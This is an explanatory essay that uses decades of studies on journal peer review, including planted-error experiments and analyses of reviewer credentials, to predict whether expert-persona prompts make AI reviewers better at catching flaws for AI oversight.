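# What peer review research predicts about expert-persona prompting for AI oversight

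## Expert personas, AI reviewers and the comparison with peer review

Expert-persona prompting means telling a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that it is an expert before giving it a task. People do this to get better answers, and often to get better criticism of a paper, a contract, a program or another model's work. Journals have long relied on human experts for such criticism, and researchers have spent decades measuring how well those experts perform. We can use those measurements to predict what effect the persona should have.

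Take an astrophysics manuscript with a flaw in it. The abstract gives the sample as 140 dwarf galaxies. The body of the paper says 14, and a table lists 14. A user who wants a model to check the manuscript might write this:

> You are a world-class astrophysicist who referees for the leading journals. Review this paper.

Or the user might write this:

> Copy out every number in the abstract. Find the same quantity in the body and the tables, and quote both passages. Report every pair that does not match. Then recompute every percentage, ratio and total.

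The first prompt is an expert persona, which gives the model a role but leaves the method open. The second is a structured prompt, which lists what to check and how, step by step. It would still be a structured prompt if it began with "You are an astrophysicist". Many prompts in real use mix the two, and when a mixed prompt does well, the role may not have helped.

The galaxy error comes from a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put it and many other errors into a real paper to see which systems would notice them. They also ran models with both kinds of prompt. The short prompt is a single sentence asking for a referee report "as if you were a journal referee". The long one is 978 lines and requires, among other things, a search of the paper for quantities that appear more than once, and a check that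 every figure or table the text mentions exists and shows what the text claims.

### Why models check other models' work

AI oversight means checking the work or conduct of AI systems, and other AI systems now do much of that checking. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use the term for models that score other models' outputs or label their training data. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call one model checking another "a default instrument of AI oversight".

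The reasons for using AI reviewers are mostly practical, since models are cheaper and faster than qualified people. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) note that coding systems produce more than anyone can read carefully, and they describe an automatic reviewer that OpenAI runs on every code change its engineers propose. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) makes the same complaint about science, where AI assistance increases the number of papers but nothing increases the attention available for reviewing them.

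Besides the problem of volume, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that even specialists often struggle to verify a model's solution to a hard problem. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the ability to give models reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance.

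An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, that reads a piece of work and reports its flaws. Its job is close to a referee's, and it can likewise reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. A referee who rejects the galaxy paper for its dull prose may be right, but only by luck. Recchia and colleagues want tests of oversight to record whether a judge found the true flaw, because a judge who is right for the wrong reasons may fail on the next case. For the same reason, a reviewer should get credit for finding an error only if it names that error.

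### The claim in its strongest form

People usually justify personas by intuition, though there is a better argument for them. According to *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), users ask a model to answer like a doctor or a lawyer and expect the answer to reflect that person's knowledge.

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents written by all sorts of people. To predict them well, the model has to capture how a professor of statistics criticises a paper and also how a first-year student does. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, wrote that GPT-3, an early large model, resembles "a superposition of authors" more than any single author. If the prompt leaves open who is writing, the model may continue the text as any of these authors would. A good prompt rules out the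 continuations the user doesn't want. For translation, Reynolds and McDonell tried a prompt in which a "masterful French translator" flawlessly translates the phrase. Such a character stands in for a long list of instructions that the user would find tedious or impossible to spell out.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the idea further. In this account, a model learns to simulate many characters during its first round of training, and a second round, post-training, selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

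A little arithmetic makes the argument concrete (the numbers are invented). Suppose that a model writing as an expert would catch the galaxy error 80% of the time, and writing as a novice 20% of the time. Let w be the weight that the prompt puts on the expert. The chance of a catch is then

w × 80% + (1 − w) × 20%.

With a bare prompt and w at 0.5, the model catches the error 50% of the time. A persona that raises w to 0.9 increases this to 74%. The improvement comes from eliciting an ability the model already had, without adding any knowledge.

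The same sum shows where the argument could fail. A persona changes w but not the 80%. Marks and colleagues accept that a model's actual capabilities limit what a character can do, however well the model has grasped that character. And w may have little room left to rise. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that post-training already promotes responses in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful. If that has already put w at 0.9, a persona can add at most six points. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested personas such as "You are an expert in math" on questions with known answers. They doubt that anyone should want a model to need a persona, since ideally it would be competent by default.

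Applied to reviewing, the claim depends on three links.

1. Being an expert predicts catching errors.
2. A prompt can give a model the trait responsible.
3. Doing so raises detection without an equal rise in false alarms.

The first link is the assumption that professors catch more errors than students do. The invented figures above depend on this assumption, with a gap between 80% and 20%. If professors overlook as many errors as students do, a model that faithfully imitates a professor will overlook as many too.

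The second link can fail even if the first holds. If experts do catch more errors, it might be because they know the field, or because they were taught to recompute the totals in every table. A persona prompt gives only the credential and relies on the model to supply the rest. If the useful part is a habit that anyone can describe, a structured prompt can describe it directly.

Evidence about human reviewers bears mostly on the first link, with some hints about the second. We need experiments on models to settle the rest. Those experiments might also show that a persona works for reasons unrelated to how human experts behave, for example because the word "expert" tends to appear near careful writing. The persona would then still be worth using, even though the comparison with peer review wouldn't explain why it works.

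### How to tell whether a reviewer is any good

In older guidance for Claude users, Anthropic enthusiastically recommended giving Claude a role. It said the right role could produce a "virtual domain expert" and that Claude "might miss critical issues" without one. In Anthropic's example, Claude called a software licence agreement standard when simply asked to analyse it, but advised against signing when the prompt made it General Counsel of a Fortune 500 company.

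This is less persuasive than it looks because the prompts differed in more than the role. The second also mentioned that the software was for the company's core data infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion. Both replies noted that the licence capped damages at $500, but only the second objected to the cap. The replies contradict each other on who would own the customer's modifications, and nobody can tell which is right because the example has a placeholder where the contract should be. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guidance, makes the more modest claim that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone". It also recommends numbered steps where order or completeness matters.

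The licence example has no answer key. Researchers create one by planting errors in a text, then count how many a reviewer reports. Litvak prefers this to treating human reviews as the standard, because those vary so much in quality. The key is still incomplete, since real papers have flaws of their own and a comment that matches no planted error may be correct. It is also unknown how closely planted errors resemble the ones authors make by accident.

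When there is an answer key, four counts describe a reviewer's performance. In another invented example, a paper has 100 checkable statements, 10 with planted errors and 90 sound, and one AI reviewer reads it under two prompts.

| | Bare prompt | Expert persona |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors reported (hits) | 4 | 6 |
| Planted errors overlooked (misses) | 6 | 4 |
| Sound statements reported as flawed (false alarms) | 9 | 27 |
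| Sound statements left alone | 81 | 63 |
| Detection rate | 4/10 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False-positive rate | 9/90 = 10% | 27/90 = 30% |
| Specificity | 81/90 = 90% | 63/90 = 70% |

The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly reports as flawed, and specificity is one minus that rate. Both rates matter, because a reviewer that flagged all 100 statements would have a detection rate of 100% and be useless. An experiment that measured only detection would show a 20-point gain from the persona, but the false-positive rate also rose by 20 points. The persona made the reviewer more likely to flag statements, but there is little sign that it made the reviewer better at telling flawed statements from sound ones.

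Whether extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they do and how much a caught error saves. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment as the chance that it is correct times what it saves, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does. Suppose a caught error saves ten minutes, checking any comment takes one minute and a false alarm wastes one more. Under the bare prompt, 4 of 13 comments are right and the average comment is worth about 1.4 minutes. Under the persona, 6 of 33 are right and the average comment is worth nothing. The persona's comments are worth more in total only if a caught error saves more than 19 minutes, as it would for a flaw that could bring down a hospital's computers.

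Inter-rater reliability measures how far scores reflect differences between the works rather than between the reviewers. Researchers often report it as the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form, the ICC is the variance between works divided by the sum of that variance and the variance among reviewers of the same work. If the variance between works is 1 and the variance among reviewers is 3, the ICC is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and most of the variance in scores comes from which reviewers scored each work.

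Reviewers can be reliable without being accurate, since two referees who both overlook the 140 galaxies agree completely. Raw agreement also overstates reliability because some of it occurs by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore build on a measure that counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce. If the two models are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their agreement is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.5.

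### Why evidence about people may not carry over

Human referees get tired and have to fit reviews around their own work, so they miss some things because they have stopped reading closely. AI models don't have these constraints. A finding about human reviewers that depends on stamina or spare time is therefore a poor guide to AI reviewers, whether the finding is favorable or unfavorable.

A credential separates people who have read the literature from those who haven't, but models have read widely whatever persona they are given. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* observed that even the models of 2022 had memorised far more medical research than any one clinician. Prompting a model as a cardiologist rather than a plumber only changes which parts of that knowledge it uses. A large gap between human experts and novices could therefore shrink to very little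 between expert and novice personas, because they share the underlying knowledge that accounts for part of the human gap.

Models also make errors that no credential screens for, and research on human peer review offers little guidance about reviewers that make them. For example, Marks and colleagues mention systems with advanced mathematical ability that still rate 9.11 as larger than 9.9.

The last difference is that models share training data, and it matters most for anyone who hopes to make up for one weak reviewer by adding more. Gorbett and colleagues set out the arithmetic. Let two reviewers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

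p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two reviewers miss 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, 0.5% of false claims get past both. At a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%. The worst case is 5%, when the weaker reviewer catches none of the false claims that the better one misses.

Human referees also share blind spots, because they have similar training and follow the same fashions, but each report comes from a different person. A user who has one model review a paper as a statistician, an astrophysicist and an editor gets three reports from the same network. In AI oversight, that network may also have produced the work under review. The OpenAI system that Trębacz and colleagues describe uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. They check for problems from this overlap by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful points on code written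 by the model and on code written by people, but they concede that no clean direct measurement exists.

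## How many planted errors journal reviewers catch

The case for expert personas assumes that real experts are good at catching errors. Medical journals have tested this by planting errors in papers and sending the papers to their own reviewers.

### Three flawed papers at the BMJ

The BMJ, a general medical journal, ran a large experiment of this kind. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether a short course makes people better reviewers, using error counts as one measure. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) examined which errors the reviewers in the same trial had found.

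The team took three published reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the new treatment. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each report. All three reports were about ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, because these topics matter in every branch of medicine. About half of the reviewers the team approached agreed to take part, and 607 entered the study. The reviewers knew the papers were part of it. They were unpaid, had three weeks to review each paper, and received the BMJ's standard guidance for reviewers.

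Two researchers who didn't know which reviewers had received training then read every report and counted the major errors it mentioned. Their counts agreed closely (ICC = 0.91), so careless marking can't explain the results.

Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. The averages for the second and third papers are probably a little high because weaker reviewers dropped out. Those who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so even a reviewer one standard deviation above the average found fewer than five of the nine errors.

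Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. This error nearly invalidates a trial, because if doctors can foresee or influence which patients get the new treatment, the two groups may differ from the start, and that may explain any difference at the end. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed out the error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject the paper.

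Schroter and colleagues warn editors particularly about errors concerning a study's context. A reviewer presumably needs knowledge from outside the manuscript to notice them, such as what earlier trials found. Richard Smith (1997), then editor of the BMJ, reported in his editorial *Peer review* that research had shown even published accounts of randomised trials often fail to mention previous trials at all.

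### What a day of training changed

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on what BMJ editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group received a home-study package by post, built from the same materials. The control group received no training. The second paper went out two or three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

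| Mean major errors found, out of nine | Control | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more error than the control group and took no longer to review it. The self-taught group found 35% of the major errors, compared with 24% for the control group. By the third paper, the gap had shrunk to about half an error for the workshop group and two thirds of an error for the self-taught group. It was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance and the number of comparisons.

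In the table, the trained groups found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, so they don't seem to have forgotten their training. The control group closed the gap by improving faster, perhaps through practice. The papers differed, so we can't tell how much of any group's improvement was real. Schroter and colleagues concluded that they couldn't recommend the course, although about four in five of the people who took it had expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, concludes from later, broader data that training may slightly improve error detection.

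Random assignment determined which reviewers received training, so the trained and untrained groups had similar credentials. The groups differed in whether they had been taught how to appraise a trial, and such teaching is closer to a structured prompt than to a persona. Even this training raised detection by only about eleven percentage points at best.

It is also unclear whether the training made reviewers better at telling good trials from bad ones or just made them harsher. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. Rejection was the right verdict because the papers were so poor. But the experiment included no sound paper and did not measure false alarms, so reviewers who had only become harsher would also have scored higher.

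### Two tests from 1998

The BMJ trial had two forerunners, both published in 1998. In the first, *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious paper about a double-blind trial in which intravenous propranolol relieved the pain of acute migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the paper and sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 203 of whom returned a review. These reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

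In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight. According to Smith, nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when they can't see who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference to the number of weaknesses found, and the group averages all lay between 1.7 and 2.1. One group received the paper in the ordinary way and didn't know they were in an experiment. Reviewers who know that a paper is a test might make less effort than usual, or more because someone is watching. The unsuspecting group did not differ significantly from the rest, so the low scores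 don't seem to be caused by reviewers knowing they were in an experiment.

Across the three experiments, reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious flaws. These figures are close partly by luck, because a detection rate depends on which errors the researchers plant, and cruder mistakes would have raised it. Even so, the reviewers missed most of the errors that experienced editors and methodologists considered major.

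The BMJ reviewers in Schroter's trial were qualified, but the test papers lay outside their own specialities. A cardiologist is less of an expert on medical records than on heart failure. This matters for personas because the results reflect the general competence that gets someone onto a journal's list of reviewers more than deep knowledge of a subject.

### Whether the reviewers stopped early

Smith's 2015 article *The peer review drugs don't work* retold the story of the eight planted errors and called peer review ineffective and "largely a lottery". The next week Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had been one of the reviewers and had not known the paper was a test. She had told the editors that it was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but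 they never asked for one. She was sure that many others had also written "a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and returned to their day jobs.

All three experiments counted the errors reviewers wrote down, which may be fewer than they noticed. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. Most reviewers did recommend rejection, so a journal that wanted only a verdict would have been fairly well served. A reader who commented under Smith's article calculated that reviewers rejected the first BMJ test paper by about two to one, the second by nearly five to one and the third by more than four to one.

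Smith's reply to Greenhalgh was that she had no evidence about what other reviewers did, and that the BMJ had run similar studies more than once. He was relying on his memory for the first point, and repeating a study doesn't help if reviewers stop early every time. The better test is to compare reviewers who rejected a paper with reviewers who didn't. Someone who is content to see a paper published, or who wants it revised, has no fatal flaw to stop at. If early stopping explains the low counts, these people should have listed more errors than the rejecters did. Baxt and colleagues reported the figures for their migraine paper:

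| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

Schroter and colleagues also found that BMJ reviewers who did not reject a paper reported fewer errors than those who did.

This does not fully answer the objection, because reviewers who notice few errors are unlikely to reject a paper, so those who didn't reject are largely those who noticed few. Their low counts show that they missed a great deal, but not how much the rejecters noticed and left out. We can calculate how much the rejecters must have left out for the reviewers as a whole to have noticed even half of the major errors. The 82 reviewers who did not reject the migraine paper reported 27% of its major errors on average. If they reported everything they noticed, the rejecters must have noticed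 66% while reporting 39%, which means they left out about two out of every five major errors they noticed.

That is possible, but other details count against it. A reviewer in a hurry to reject a paper would leave out the minor errors first, yet the rejecters reported at least as many minor errors as anyone else. A hurried reviewer would also presumably report the most damaging flaws. Few flaws are worse than a conclusion that the results don't support, and 68% of the reviewers missed that one. Even if everyone who did not reject the paper missed it, more than two in five of the rejecters must have missed it too.

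Greenhalgh's case is less typical than she supposed. If the three flaws she found were all among the eight that the BMJ had planted, she did better than the median reviewer, who found two. The 16% who found none can hardly have stopped because they had found enough planted errors. Some of them may have objected to weaknesses already in the original paper, but those didn't count toward their score.

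In a later study, *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked doctors, scientists and medical students in seven countries to check the tables and figures of one published article, on stem-cell treatment for heart failure, for discrepancies, without asking for a verdict on the article. They defined a discrepancy as two statements that cannot both be true. The discrepancies were already in the published article and had not been planted. For instance, the article gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, although any percentage of such a group must be a multiple of 0.5%. It also gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3, when it should have been −7.

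The article contained 39 discrepancies, and the 260 readers missed 95.3% of them. 62% of readers found none. Half of the readers were medical students, so this was not a test of experts, but the median number found by everyone else was also zero. Readers who had published research and spent at least the typical amount of time on the task found 11.5%. None of the readers had to decide whether to reject the article, so none could have stopped for the reason Greenhalgh gives.

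Boredom may be one reason they stopped. The typical reader spent only 20 minutes, and those who took longer found somewhat more. But when Cole and colleagues asked the readers afterwards what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. The readers knew what they were supposed to find but had no procedure for finding it, so many read the way people normally read a paper, comparing the treatment groups or working out what the trial showed.

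Early stopping probably does lower the counts, and mostly among the reviewers who rejected. It doesn't turn them into good detectors. The experiments do suggest that experts are better at judging a bad paper than at listing what is wrong with it, though their verdicts depend on more than the flaws they find. In Godlee and colleagues' test, hiding the authors' names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, while the number of weaknesses reported stayed the same. (The estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval reaches all the way to no effect.)

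### The prediction for personas

Greenhalgh's objection is a better defense of peer review than of expert personas. If real experts see eight flaws and write down three, a model that imitates their reports will also write down three, which doesn't help a user who wants to know everything that is wrong with a paper.

The measured detection rates also shrink the predicted gain from an expert persona. With the invented rates of 80% for an expert and 20% for a novice, raising the weight on the expert from 0.5 to 0.9 added 24 percentage points to the chance of catching an error. If the expert's rate is instead 30%, which is about what journals found, the same shift adds only four points, from 25% to 29%. And if a model already catches more than 30% of such errors without a persona, becoming more like a human referee would make it worse at catching them.

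The 20% for novices is still a guess, because none of the three journal experiments gave its test papers to people without qualifications. The experiments therefore don't show how much better experts do than novices. Reviewers also miss some errors because they are rushed or tired, so a model may well catch more than a third of planted errors. If it does, the persona wouldn't be the reason, because a model doesn't rush or tire even without one.

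Because experts are themselves weak at detecting errors, **an AI reviewer given an expert persona but no instructions on how to check the work should catch few more planted errors than the same model without the persona.** This prediction would be wrong if the persona alone greatly raised the detection rate without a matching rise in false alarms.

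## Whether a reviewer's credentials predict a good review

The average journal reviewer misses most planted errors, but a minority may still catch nearly all of them. If those reviewers tended to be professors or leaders of large studies, a persona with such a position would at least give the model the right people to imitate. Several journals have checked whether credentials predict which of their reviewers do better.

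### The careers of 306 reviewers

*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) studied *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the journal whose reviewers had earlier read the fictitious migraine paper. Its editors rate every review from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 are unsatisfactory, 3 is satisfactory, and 5 means the review would be hard to improve.

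Callaham and Tercier sent a survey about training and career to 430 of the journal's regular reviewers and got usable answers from 306. Over four years, these reviewers had written 2,856 reviews, which 32 editors had rated. They had finished their specialist training almost 16 years earlier on average. Of the group, 61% were associate or full professors, 62% had led a research project with its own grant, and 31% had a degree in epidemiology or statistics.

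The analysis asked which traits separate acceptable reviews (3 or more) from unacceptable ones, and which separate excellent reviews (4 or 5) from merely satisfactory ones. It adjusted for all the traits together, so that professors, for example, would get no credit for an advantage that really comes from working at a university. Academic rank, formal training in appraising studies and having led a funded project predicted nothing. Four traits did make a difference to at least one of the outcomes:

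| Trait (odds ratio) | Acceptable rather than unacceptable | Excellent rather than satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a university-run hospital | 1.85 | 1.42 |
| Has formally reviewed grant applications | 1.89 | no clear effect |
| Sits on a journal's editorial board | no clear effect | 1.79 |
| Sits on a research ethics board | 0.60 | 0.72 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a good review with and without a trait. If 90% of a reviewer's reviews are good, the odds are 9 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.85 raises those odds to 16.65 to 1, which means about 94% of the reviews are good. Nobody has a good explanation for why ethics board members did worse.

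The paper's abstract also lists relative youth among the significant predictors, and *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007), an editorial in the same issue, repeated the claim. But in the paper's results, reviewers within ten years of their training did better only before the adjustment for other traits.

A trait can have a real effect on review quality and still be useless for choosing reviewers. Callaham and Tercier measured usefulness by the area under the ROC curve. A statistical model uses only a reviewer's survey answers to estimate how likely their review is to be acceptable. The area under the curve is the share of all pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable review in which the acceptable review gets the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. A perfect model would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5.

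The model scored 0.52 for acceptable reviews and 0.53 for excellent ones. An editor who knew everything in the survey would therefore pick the better of two reviews about 52 or 53 times in 100.

These scores are a little lower than the odds ratios would suggest. Working in a university hospital, for example, had an odds ratio of 1.85 and applied to 57% of reviewers. By a rough calculation, those reviewers wrote about 58% of the acceptable reviews and 43% of the unacceptable ones, so that trait alone should score about 0.58. Even that score would be a poor basis for choosing a reviewer, since the favoured group would still write more than two in five of the bad reviews.

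### Four earlier studies

Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of the question. Stossel's, which covered a year of reviews at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, comes closest to testing the "world-class" persona. It classified reviewers both by rank and by whether they were reputed to be leaders in the field. Reviewers with both high rank and a leader's reputation did worst and refused most often to review. The evidence is rough because Stossel didn't specify how the editors decided who was a leader.

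The other three studies covered a journal of general internal medicine (Evans), the BMJ (Black) and a radiology journal (Kliewer). Evans, McNutt and Fletcher (1993), in *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews*, worked from reviewers' CVs. This is how the traits that a persona might mention fared:

| Did it predict better reviews? | Callaham and Tercier | Evans and colleagues | Black | Kliewer |
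|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior academic rank | No | No | No | No |
| Editorial board | For excellent reviews only | No | No | Not studied |
| Reviewing grants or sitting on a funding body | For acceptable reviews only | No | No | Not studied |
| Training in statistics, epidemiology or research methods | Weak trend for one outcome | Only before adjustment | Yes | Not studied |
| Youth | Only before adjustment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

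Of the credentials in the table, academic rank has most consistently failed to predict a good review. In Evans's data, 37% of full professors wrote good reviews, compared with 39% of associate professors and 51% of assistant professors and fellows, though a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

Black's study gives the best evidence that reviewers with statistical training write better reviews. Four BMJ editors rated reviews of 420 manuscripts, and only younger age and training in epidemiology or statistics were associated with higher scores. In an early version of the analysis, in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*, trained reviewers scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a trained reviewer would outscore an untrained one about 57 times in 100. (The last line of that abstract links better reviews to older reviewers, which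 contradicts its own results.) In the final version, age and training together explained only 2% of the variance in review quality.

The effect may also depend on what counts as training. Callaham and Tercier counted only a degree in statistics or epidemiology as training, and found a weak trend towards acceptable reviews (p = 0.09) and no sign of an effect on excellent ones. Trials that add a statistician to a journal's usual reviewers test this more directly. Editors don't seem to choose reviewers mainly for their expertise in research methods. In a survey of clinical journals reported at the same 1997 congress, they rated expertise in the subject higher.

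### Where the 87% comes from

Another result from Evans and colleagues seems to contradict all this. A reviewer who was under 40, came from a top institution, was well known to the editor and didn't know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review. A reviewer with none of these characteristics had a 7% chance.

These are the two extremes. The odds at 87% are about 89 times the odds at 7%, so if the four characteristics contributed equally, each would multiply the odds by about three. A reviewer would then have a 19% chance of writing a good review with one characteristic, 42% with two, and 69% with three. Overall, 43% of the reviews were good, so for a reviewer with two of the characteristics, the model does no better than guessing the average.

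According to Callaham and Tercier, only 4% of Evans's reviewers, about eight of the 201, had all four characteristics. The area under the curve depends on every pair of reviews, and most pairs don't compare one of those eight with someone from the opposite extreme. Evans and colleagues also fitted the model behind the 87% to the same reviews it describes, which usually makes a model look better than it would on new reviews.

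Even so, the four characteristics probably predicted review quality better among Evans's reviewers than the survey answers did at *Annals*. But two of the four aren't credentials. Whether a reviewer knows the authors' names depends on the journal, and *Annals* hides them from all its reviewers, so it could not have distinguished one *Annals* reviewer from another. Being well known to the editor may just mean that the editor has seen the person's earlier reviews. Callaham and Tercier left such judgements out of their study because they considered them too subjective to reproduce.

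The remaining predictors are youth and a top institution. A persona prompt can easily specify the institution, but "world-renowned professor with decades of experience" describes someone well past 40.

### What editors' ratings leave out

Nearly all of this evidence relies on editors' opinions of reviews, and a review they like may still have missed a fatal flaw. Editors at *Annals* rate a review by how useful it is to them and to the authors. When Davis (2011) discussed a later study of the journal's ratings in *That Certain Age*, a commenter objected that a brilliant senior researcher who glances at a paper and correctly recommends rejecting it would get a bad score for not helping the authors. Greenhalgh defended her short report to the BMJ in much the same way.

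*Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews of manuscripts* (Callaham, Baxt and colleagues, 1998) compared editors' ratings of 124 reviewers with the number of planted flaws each had reported in the migraine paper. The correlation was 0.53, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. But ratings account for only about 28% of the variance in flaws reported (0.53 squared), so senior reviewers could be somewhat better at finding errors than their ratings suggest.

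In the discrepancy test by Cole and colleagues, published researchers who took their time did better than the readers as a whole. This is a hint that credentials predict a good review, but the comparison doesn't separate experience from effort.

If senior reviewers' skill is hard to see only because their reports are short, it should show up among long reports. In *Can Sex and Seniority Predict the Quality of a Journal Reviewer's Manuscript Critique?*, Jamorabo, Deek and colleagues (2021) compared 124 reviewers for a radiation oncology journal, half of them senior and half junior. They used only reviews that asked for major revisions, because the others were often too brief to analyse, and this excluded any quick rejections. Raters scored each review with a validated questionnaire, and neither seniority nor the h-index, a measure of a researcher's publications and citations, made a difference.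 The study included only one review per person, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Another problem is that *Annals* had already stopped using its worst reviewers. Suppose a journal tries out 100 professors and 100 junior doctors, and 80 of the professors are good reviewers but only 40 of the juniors are. If the journal drops everyone who isn't good, rank will no longer predict who is good among the 120 who remain, although it predicted this strongly at the start. Something like this may have happened at *Annals*, where only 7% of the reviews in the survey study were unsatisfactory. Raloff (2009), in *Peer review: No improvement with practice*, reported that Callaham, the journal's editor-in-chief, called its experience "a best-case scenario" for this reason.

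Ratings of the journal's newcomers suggest that the selection didn't hide very much. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) followed 46 new reviewers whom the journal had not yet had a chance to weed out. Their average rating was about 3.5, close to the established pool's 3.6. If selection had removed many bad reviewers, the newcomers should have been clearly worse. But 46 people is a small sample, and the typical newcomer had already published three or four papers as first author.

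Like the planted-error experiments, these studies included only qualified reviewers. They compared professors with assistant professors, and decorated researchers with ordinary ones, so basic competence may still matter a lot even if differences above that level matter little.

### Whether good reviewers stay good

Credentials might also predict little because each reviewer writes good and bad reviews at random, in which case no fact about the person could help. García-Doval (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a letter about the survey study, asked whether good reviewers stay good, as editors assume when they go back to the same people. Callaham (2007), in a reply with the same title, answered that good reviewers on average keep producing good reviews for many years, although a modest proportion get worse and the journal had eventually retired some who had been reliable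 for a long time.

The ratings support him. In the 1998 study, the ICC for ratings of the same reviewer was 0.44. Callaham and Baxt's team interpreted this as the reviewer accounting for 20% of the variance in ratings, although on the usual reading of an ICC the share would be 44%. By either figure, some people are consistently better at reviewing than others. Callaham and Tercier also repeated their analysis using each reviewer's average score, which reduces the effect of chance in single reviews, and credentials predicted review quality no better.

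The later study that Davis discussed followed about 1,500 reviewers over 14 years, and 92% of them got worse. The decline was only about 0.04 points a year on the five-point scale. Callaham said in his talk that an editor would notice a change of about half a point, which would take more than twelve years at that rate. So reviewers don't improve with experience, but most decline slowly.

Kulstad (2007), in another letter titled *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, suggested that the missing variable was time. Younger reviewers may do better because they have more of it, and people who sit on ethics boards or review for several journals may do worse because they have less. Callaham replied only to García-Doval. Earlier evidence on time was mixed. Evans and colleagues found that reviewers who spent more time wrote better reviews, but the link disappeared once they took other traits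 into account, and Black found that the time reviewers reported spending did not predict review quality.

Davis, too, thought that senior people lose motivation as other duties compete for their attention, and found this a more convincing explanation than declining mental ability. If he and Kulstad are right, younger reviewers' advantage shouldn't carry over to AI models, which have no competing duties, and there is no more reason to tell a model that it is 35 than to tell it that it is a professor.

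### Which personas should help least

Callaham and Tercier suggested that reviewing may be like "common sense", hard to define and teach, because good reviewers may recognise complex patterns without working through a paper piece by piece. Houry's trial fits this idea. Half of the new reviewers could discuss their first three reviews with a mentor from the journal's top 5%, but their ratings ended up no better than the other half's.

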